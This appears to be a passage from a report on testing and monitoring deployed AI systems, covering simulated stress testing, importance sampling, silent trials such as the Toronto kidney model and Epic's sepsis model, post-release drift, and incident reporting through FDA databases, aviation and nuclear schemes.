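Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the first pilot took to respond to a warning. That pilot then followed the instruction to climb and flew up towards the other aircraft. Other near collisions were much less plausible and involved, for example, a pilot who first did the opposite of what the system advised. The researchers passed their findings to the team developing ACAS X. In about six million random simulations of another version of the system, one encounter in 5,700 ended in a near collision, so the 18% mostly reflects how well the search finds failures and is a poor measure of the risk of flying.

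A variant of the method runs an old and a new version of a system side by side to find situations in which only the new one fails. This could help the operator of a little-used system after an update, when the new version has no track record.

The search also works on commercial products. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's software in simulation. As a car cut in ahead, they added errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the collision rate under those conditions below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing learned which errors to add and caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

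That percentage isn't a failure rate either, because the algorithm chose the errors to cause collisions. The researchers set even the random errors at the largest size that a safety requirement might allow, rather than basing them on measurements of a real sensor.

Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing tends to find one pattern of failure and repeat it. A second algorithm, which learned to generate a range of dangerous errors, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more likely to happen in reality. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time whatever its software did. Computing cost about two cents per collision for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for the other algorithm. The search would therefore be cheap for a small operator that already has a good simulator.

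### Importance sampling

Testers can sometimes make failures frequent and still work out how rare they really are. The technique is called importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues' method for estimating harmful answers is one example. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in real use / probability of the conditions in the simulation

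The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose an AI controller starts up a chemical reactor and relies on two temperature sensors. Each sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty at any start-up, independently of the other. If both are faulty, the controller overheats the reactor half the time. The real failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 20,000 start-ups, so random simulation would take 20,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

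The tester instead gives each sensor a 50% chance of being faulty. Both are then faulty in a quarter of the runs, so 1,000 runs produce about 125 failures. Each has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004, and the estimate is

125 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. Random simulation would need almost three million runs to be as precise.

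The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the system can also fail in a way the tester didn't think of. Suppose that the controller also overheats the reactor once in 10,000 start-ups when both sensors work, because of a sticking valve. The true failure rate is then about three in 20,000. But both sensors work in only a quarter of the simulated runs, so there is a 97.5% chance that 1,000 runs will include no valve failure. In that case, the estimate stays at one in 20,000, a third of the true rate. If a valve failure does occur, its weight is almost 4 and the estimate jumps to about one in 250, about 27 times the true rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) likewise reports that estimates become less stable when failures fall in several separate regions.

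The weights also depend on accurate estimates of the real probabilities. If frost tends to disable both sensors together, both might be faulty once in 1,000 start-ups instead of once in 10,000. The true failure rate would then be ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal it. A plant with few start-ups on record may have little evidence about how often its sensors fail together.

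The most advanced use of the technique has been with language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it produced a chosen kind of output more often, then corrected their estimates for the change. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

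The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. The larger model had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also estimates the probability of failure for one fixed input, so the operator of the advisory model could use it to study a question about contradictory sources but not to discover that such questions are a problem.

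### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulation may produce failures that would not happen in the real world, or miss failures that would. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how researchers repeated simulated scenarios on a test track with a real self-driving car. They made eight runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation. Five of these runs were unsafe on the track too, and one ended in a collision. Of the runs that the simulation had predicted would be safe, 93.3% were safe on the track.

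Even the safe scenarios could differ a lot from the simulation. In one run, the car passed 1.94 metres from the nearest obstacle, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. In another scenario, the smallest distance on the track varied from 3 to 14 metres between runs.

There were few runs, but the results suggest that simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Engineers can investigate a simulated failure and drop it if it turns out to be false. But if about one in 15 of the runs that pass in simulation would be unsafe in reality, no number of simulated runs can support a claim that the failure rate is one in 20,000.

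Track tests are expensive, and nobody can repeat a simulated explosion in a real plant. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) suggest a cheaper check in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. Engineers describe the failed scenario in a formal language, and a program searches recorded data from real roads for scenes that match. The engineers then run the system on those scenes to see whether it still fails. A hospital could similarly search its archive for real scans that resemble a simulated one. The check works only if the archive contains a match, and the rare conditions that made simulation necessary are the least likely to appear in it. An operator can collect more ordinary cases by running the system on live ones without using its output, but it may wait years for an emergency.

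## Silent trials and local monitoring

In a silent trial, a system processes live cases as they arrive, but the people who make the decisions don't see its outputs. The operator stores the outputs and later compares them with what turned out to be true. Hospitals also call this shadow mode. It lets them test a model on real patients without a wrong output affecting anyone's treatment.

### A trial that found a fault

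*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its developers trained it on images of 1,643 kidneys, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the same collection. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

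The trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors assessed and treated patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions. The team later looked up which patients the doctors had chosen to operate on, and used those decisions as the ground truth.

On the 523 kidneys in the trial, the AUROC was 0.50. At the cut-off score the team had chosen in advance, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. It missed none of the 136 obstructed kidneys, so a check that counted only missed cases would have found no errors.

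The patients in the trial were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team could not have found this fault by testing on old records, because those were in the same format as the training images.

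The team had tried several fixes on the same cases, so it needed new cases to check that the last fix hadn't worked by luck. It retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was at least 0.91. The model caught at least 97% of the obstructed kidneys but still wrongly flagged almost half of the others.

### What live cases add

Live data also differ from old records in their timing. An old record may contain a blood test result that was still pending when the model would have needed to make its prediction. According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent evaluation tests whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

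A trial reveals more about a model's accuracy when the actual outcomes are known sooner. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long 1,052 young patients would stay and each prediction could be checked when the patient went home.

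Cancer takes much longer to confirm. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months. That was too short to learn which patients had lung cancer, so they assumed that 1% had a detectable tumour. To estimate how many cancers the system would catch, they tested it on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer, and it flagged 95.9%. The silent run mainly measured workload. With the same settings, the system would have moved 21.6% of all X-rays up the queue.

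The older cases included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. The 95.9% therefore doesn't measure how well the system would catch tumours that radiologists miss, which is where a second reader would be most useful.

A silent trial is harder to arrange for a model that people consult. The 40 analysts in the running example would have to type questions to the advisory model and receive no answers, and few would keep that up. The operator could instead give the model questions that analysts already send to colleagues and compare its answers with the colleagues' replies. Even then, the trial would cover only opening questions, because an analyst's follow-up depends on the first answer. A three-month trial would cover about 2,500 questions and have a 12% chance of including a severe failure. It would be much better at finding common faults, such as a database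 that the model can't reach.

### What hidden outputs cannot show

A silent trial can't show how people will act on a system's outputs, because nobody sees them. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run can suggest that a system would save pathologists time, but can't establish that it does.

People may also use a good model badly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after its development. One recorded a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's answer too readily. In another, people reading brain scans performed better on average with help from a language model, but the help also led them to change some decisions wrongly.

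Staff may not have time to respond to every alert, either. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records of 85,160 patient visits to eight New York hospitals to study alerts for sepsis, an extreme and often deadly reaction to infection. It found that when staff capacity is limited, a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC. So after a silent trial, an operator still needs a stage in which a few users see the outputs and someone records what they do.

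Hospitals have little guidance on any of this. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (February 2026) announced a scoping review (a survey of existing research) of silent trials around the world. Lana Tikhomirov and her colleagues found no formal guidelines and large differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The reviewers belong to the CANAIRI project, which is writing guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's case for evaluating AI locally.

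### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals skip local testing, so a poor model can stay in use for a long time. One example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes so that hospitals could alert staff when the score was high.

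*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), an early outside check, found the model moderately accurate in a group of five hospitals and better than their existing warning system.

Two years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported much worse results from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Doctors had not given antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases it caught, so its alerts seldom identified sepsis that staff had not already acted on.

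Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about when sepsis begins. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Only about 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

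According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of it. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. But a warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor acts, which favours the Michigan definition. Later evidence suggests that Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, whose cohorts totalled 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 in the validations cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the reassuring check of 2019 may have been accurate for its own five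 hospitals.

About three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan results. The number of users did little to shorten that time, because when the model missed a case, it gave no alert. A doctor who diagnosed sepsis without an alert had little reason to report the missing one, and no single doctor could see that the model had missed two thirds of cases. Michigan found this by comparing all the scores with all the outcomes, using data that hospitals already collect.

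Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022 with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the old version, covering 77,000 patients, which suggested that the model may have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

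The new version performed better than the old one in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. False alarms remain common with the new version, as only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis at a cut-off that caught 60% of cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, and 95 were using the new one.

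The same study gives a good reason to test locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while another health system had to set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied the other system's setting. The researchers would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital in that position can still run a new version silently while the old one keeps raising alerts.

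### Decline after release

A model that passes its silent trial can still get worse. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met their targets beforehand, and nobody changed the models during those months.

He measured AUROC and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. The calibration slope should be 1. A lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

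| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | AUROC from month six | Slope before release | Slope from month six | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

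Calibration worsened first in the intensive care and sepsis systems. In their first six months, the AUROC fell by only 0.01, while the calibration slope dropped to 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would have noticed little wrong, even though the number of patients above the alert level could already have changed. In the scan system, the AUROC fell by 0.03 over the same period, but the calibration slope changed comparatively little.

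Kopanitsa also looked for signs of declining performance that can be measured without knowing patients' outcomes. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing. In three, it also tended to be worse when data arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had no clear link to calibration in any of the systems. In the first two systems, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. These problems appeared before or alongside the decline in performance, and the operator could count them immediately.

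The study has one author, covers one organisation and doesn't identify the systems or their suppliers. It found that missing inputs and poor calibration occurred together, but not whether one caused the other. El Arab and colleagues provide some support by citing an earlier study in which calibration also worsened while the AUROC stayed fairly stable. They also cite a hospital model whose performance held steady as conditions changed, so decline isn't inevitable.

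Even the least used of the four systems made 68,000 predictions, about seven times as many as the advisory model makes in a year. Kopanitsa found that estimates over short periods were less stable, especially for the systems with fewer predictions. A small operator's monthly calibration figures could therefore vary a good deal by chance, and missing inputs may be more practical to monitor.

### How many judged cases it takes

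Suppose that the advisory model normally gives acceptable answers 95% of the time, and that its operator wants to know if this share falls. The operator judges a random sample of answers and raises an alarm if there are too many bad ones. If the alarm should sound by mistake only 5% of the time, and should have an 80% chance of catching a real fall from accuracy p₀ to p₁, the required number of judged cases is roughly

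n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The difference between the two accuracies is squared in the denominator, so halving the fall that the operator wants to detect multiplies the number of cases by about four. An operator who judges all 40 answers each working day gets results far sooner than one who judges two a day:

| Fall in accuracy | Judged cases needed | At 40 a day | At two a day |
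|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 45 | just over a day | one month |
| 95% to 90% | about 150 | four days | three and a half months |
| 95% to 93% | about 820 | four weeks | 20 months |
| 95% to 94% | about 3,100 | under four months | six years |

(Exact calculations give slightly larger numbers for the smallest samples.)

A hospital can detect a large fault from very few cases. If it expected a sepsis model to catch 60% of cases and the model caught only 33%, as Epic's did in Michigan, about 20 patients with sepsis would be enough to suggest a problem. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, about 300 hospital stays would include that many patients. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would reach 300 in two months, if it had chosen a definition of sepsis and someone checked the records.

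Changes in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. If the advisory model's severe failures became three times as common, its accuracy would fall only from 99.995% to 99.985%, and 40 users could not produce enough data to show this in time to be useful.

An operator who repeats the test every month also has to allow for false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A stricter threshold reduces this chance, but then it takes more cases to detect a real fall in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists the shortage of correct answers to check outputs against among the unsolved problems of such testing.

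Detection takes even longer when the correct answers arrive late. For example, a clinic might use a diagnostic model on ten patients a week and learn each true diagnosis eight weeks later. If the model's accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, the clinic needs 15 weeks to see 150 patients and another eight weeks for the last diagnoses to arrive. By then the clinic has used the model on 230 patients, and the model has made about a dozen more mistakes than it would have at its old accuracy.

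An operator can monitor some warning signs without waiting for ground truth. If the share of cases with a missing input rises from 2% to 6%, the same formula gives about 120 cases needed to detect the change, which is three working days for the advisory model. Its operator could also count how often a search returns no documents or a source fails to load. A rise in these counts doesn't prove that the answers have become worse, but the operator can use it to decide when to judge more of them.

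When doctors act on a model's outputs, they change the outcomes used to judge the model. If early treatment prevents a patient's sepsis, for example, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. El Arab and colleagues cite research in which successful models appeared to get worse for this reason and retraining them on the resulting data would have done harm. A silent trial avoids this problem because nobody acts on the model's outputs, so its results are worth keeping as a baseline for later comparisons.

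### Checking every output

Staff could check all of the roughly 40 answers that the advisory model gives each working day. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may accept it too readily, so it helps if they work out their own answer before looking, at least for a sample of questions. Some mistakes come to light only later. In one study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, a hospital had consultants give a second reading after the AI's and tracked patients who returned. An operator of an advisory model could likewise go back to old answers once events have shown whether they were right.

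Even careful reviewers miss errors, and an operator can measure how many by planting some. Someone who isn't a reviewer collects answers known to be wrong, for instance from red-teaming or a silent trial, and mixes them with the real answers in the review queue. The planted answers must go only to the reviewers, so that no analyst acts on one, and the organiser removes them from the records afterwards.

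Suppose the operator plants 50 errors in a year, about one a week, and the reviewers catch 40, or 80%. If they also find 60 real errors, the real total is probably about 75 (60/0.8), which means they missed about 15. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so the number missed could be between about 7 and 30. Ten planted errors would be far too few, because if the reviewers caught eight, the range would be 49% to 94%.

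The average detection rate can hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. Of the 50 planted errors, the reviewers might have caught 24 of the 25 invented sources but only 16 of the 25 answers that ignored a contradiction between sources. In the running example, all of the advisory model's severe failures are of the second kind, so the relevant detection rate is 64%. If the reviewers found no severe failures in a year, the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3/0.64, or about 4.7 severe failures a year, instead of three.

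Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than real ones, so these figures are probably too optimistic. Real errors that users noticed by chance are better to plant than invented ones, although they are probably still easier to spot than errors nobody has noticed. Planting may also make reviewers more alert, since someone who finds a wrong answer every week has a reason to keep looking, while someone waiting for a severe failure that comes once in two years may stop expecting it. The measured rate applies only while the planting continues, so the operator should keep planting errors for as long as it relies on the reviewers.

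## Field incident reporting

A reviewer who catches a wrong answer can correct it, but people at other sites that use the same system won't know about the error unless someone tells them. An incident report is an account, sent to a developer, an operator or an authority, of a failure that someone saw in real use. If a system has few users, reports from other sites may be the only warning a site gets of a severe failure before it happens there.

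Few failures lead to a useful report, because cases drop out at every step of the process. Someone has to notice the failure, suspect the AI and file a report. Someone else then has to classify the report, pool it with others and compare the total with how much people use the system.

### From a failure to a report

People notice failures most easily when they cause harm, but most failures don't. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes two studies of language models that advised clinicians in Kenya. In the first, reviewers checked 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians had copied 67 of these recommendations into their final notes. In the second, a trial with 9,691 patients, investigators linked no serious adverse events to the AI. A reporting scheme that relied on injuries would probably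 have received no reports from the trial, even if the model gave harmful advice as often as in the first study.

Experts can also accept an output without realising it is wrong. In an experiment that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, a deliberately biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Missing outputs are even harder to notice, as when Epic's sepsis model gave no alert.

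The person who notices a problem then has to suspect the AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have had nothing to do with the AI, since these devices also have cables and batteries that can fail. But a nurse who sees a wrong reading on a screen usually can't tell which part caused it.

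People can also wrongly blame the AI. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

Filing a report takes time, and the user may have to admit relying on a wrong answer. The running example assumes that users report a tenth of the severe failures they notice. This could mean that half of them suspect the AI and a fifth of those file a report. Privacy is another obstacle. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and other details in incident reports could reveal who was using a system. In an office with 40 users, the subject of the question may be enough to identify the person who asked it.

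An operator can make filing a report much easier by putting a report button next to each answer. The button would attach the question, sources, time and model version, which people often leave out when they fill in a form themselves. The user would only have to add a sentence about what was wrong.

### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA keeps reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Their final dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports.

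According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The first figure seems too high, because the top four product types make up only 82% of the reports in the paper's own counts. Either way, two products account for 63% of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275).

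Products with many reports may not be worse than the rest, since they may simply have more users or more conscientious manufacturers. A small number of reports isn't reassuring either. One remote patient monitoring system had only two, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation. Location is also missing from 90% of reports about medical devices in general, but it matters more for AI because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Without a date, an investigator may not know which version of the software was running. According to an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. Manufacturers sometimes try to get the missing details later, but in one report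 the maker of the glucose monitor noted that the user had refused to help its staff look for the fault.

Each report must also be labelled a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues found that 91% of the AI reports were labelled malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. The labels were often misleading. Relatives reported the only two deaths to the maker of the glucose monitor, but one said the death was unrelated and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. Some "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. In one "injury", an analyst's mistake gave a heart patient a false all-clear.

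The database contains few reports of near misses, failures that could have caused harm but didn't. In a separate analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses are especially valuable to a small operator because they can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt.

### Why a wrong prediction fits no category

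Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a certain disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked correctly, because its estimate left a 20% chance of no disease. So the wrong prediction isn't clearly a malfunction, and it doesn't count as an injury or death unless it leads to harm.

The fault becomes visible only in a group of patients. If the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease and only 30 have it, its predictions are too high. Even ten patients could be enough, because if the predictions were accurate, the chance that three or fewer of the ten would have the disease is less than one in 1,000. But ten doctors with one patient each would have no reason to file a report, and a doctor who did would be describing a single miss that could easily have been bad luck.

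Other faults in AI systems also can't be detected unless someone compares cases. A model may become less accurate as its patients change, do worse for one ethnic group, or give very different answers for two similar people. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on changes to training data and conditions of use, along with the results of checks for unstable predictions. This would help, but a manufacturer can only check its model's predictions against outcomes if hospitals share those outcomes.

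An advisory model's severe failures are easier to recognise individually, because a confident recommendation that ignores contradictory evidence is wrong even if the advice turns out well. The operator's report form should therefore have a category for wrong outputs, with space to add the correct answer once it is known. It should also let people report answers they only suspect are wrong, because the correct answer may not be known for months.

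### What recalls add

A recall corrects a faulty device or removes it from use. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. Half of these recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation.

The researchers searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for the 903 devices. They found no matching report or notice for 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. They searched by name, so they may have missed some reports. Still, a lack of reports seems to be weak evidence that a device has no serious fault.

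Ren and colleagues then estimated which features predicted a recall, expressing the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a device with the feature was twice as likely to be recalled as a similar device without it.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
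| Reports with too little information to identify the problem | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| No information on whether a clinical study was done | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

Only the first result clearly excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. The evidence on missing clinical studies, which the paper emphasises, is weak once other features are taken into account. The recall rates before that adjustment look more striking, at 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% where the information was missing. The analysis counts any problem reported by August 2024, so some reports may have come after the recall.

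Hardware faults may be easier to notice than wrong predictions, which would partly explain the first result. If so, recalls are a poor guide to wrong predictions, the failures that matter most in a system that only gives advice.

An earlier study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, covered by MedTech Dive in August 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% happened within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which supports the simple rates in Ren and colleagues' data.

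Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices in Dai's study but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Dai thinks the reason is an authorisation route that usually doesn't require clinical studies, and these companies did skip validation more often. Their products may also have more users, which would make faults more likely to be found. In that case, some little-used devices may have escaped recall because nobody had found their faults.

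### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. By then the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters.

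At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head. Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery have sued, and both claim the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link between the AI and any injury.

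Nobody has confirmed the reports. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same event and that they can't establish blame on their own. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The software that tracks the instruments may be a separate part of the system, so even a confirmed tracking error wouldn't show that the AI had failed.

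Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or from fewer than three a year to about 25. But the number of operations could have grown too. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons used TruDi 5,000 times in the first period and 60,000 times in the second. The rate would be about one report per 600 operations in both periods, and the AI would have made no visible difference. With only 20,000 operations in the second period, the rate would have roughly tripled, to one in 200.

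A higher rate still wouldn't prove that the AI was the cause. Surgeons may have started using the device for harder operations, or become more willing to report problems after hearing about the lawsuits. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know how many operations used each version of the software and whether the AI features were on. They could then compare similar operations with and without the AI, which the reports give them good reason to do.

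### How aviation and nuclear power share reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

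The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the following year. It soon decided that pilots would report more freely to an organisation with no power to punish them, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. NASA's analysts can ask the reporter questions before they remove names and other identifying details. They publish the anonymous reports and send warnings to people who can fix the problem. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

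The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year. NASA cautions that they can't show how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary. They are still useful because a pilot can learn about a hazard at an airport without encountering it first.

Reports about a niche AI system could go to someone who cannot punish the user. Removing names would protect users less in an office of 40 people, where colleagues could guess who had asked a question. Combining reports from several offices before circulating them would protect users better.

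Nuclear power is closer to a niche system in scale, with a little over 400 power reactors worldwide and many differences between their designs. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed off the leak in time. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake, and much of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had tried to get a warning sent to its customers after the first event, but none had reached Three Mile Island.

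Countries with nuclear plants began sharing reports soon afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. National authorities submit accounts of events that other countries could learn from, covering what happened, what caused it and what the plant changed. The system receives fewer than about 100 reports in a typical year, so specialists can read every one. Only participants can read the full reports, which makes it easier to be frank.

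This approach suits rare failures better than MAUDE does, because a single well-investigated event can be enough for other plants to act. But it only works if they do act. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The industry knew about this long before 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

AI operators would also have to deal with software changing much faster than reactors do, so a report about last year's model may not apply to this year's. But two copies of the same model are more alike than any two reactors, so when a question causes a failure at one site, operators at all the other sites can try it within minutes.

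### What pooling twenty sites changes

Suppose 20 offices use the same advisory model, each with 40 users and 10,000 uses a year. The failure rate and the chances of noticing and reporting a failure are the same as before.

| | One site | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Severe failures a year | 0.5 | 10 |
| Reports of severe failures a year | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Average wait for a report | 40 years | 2 years |
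| Chance of at least one report in five years | 12% | 92% |
| Chance of at least two reports in five years | 0.7% | 71% |

The last row matters because two reports can be compared, while an operator may dismiss a single one as a fluke.

Better reporting and pooling work well together. If users reported half of the severe failures they noticed instead of a tenth, a single site would still wait an average of eight years for a report, while the 20 sites together would receive one about every five months.

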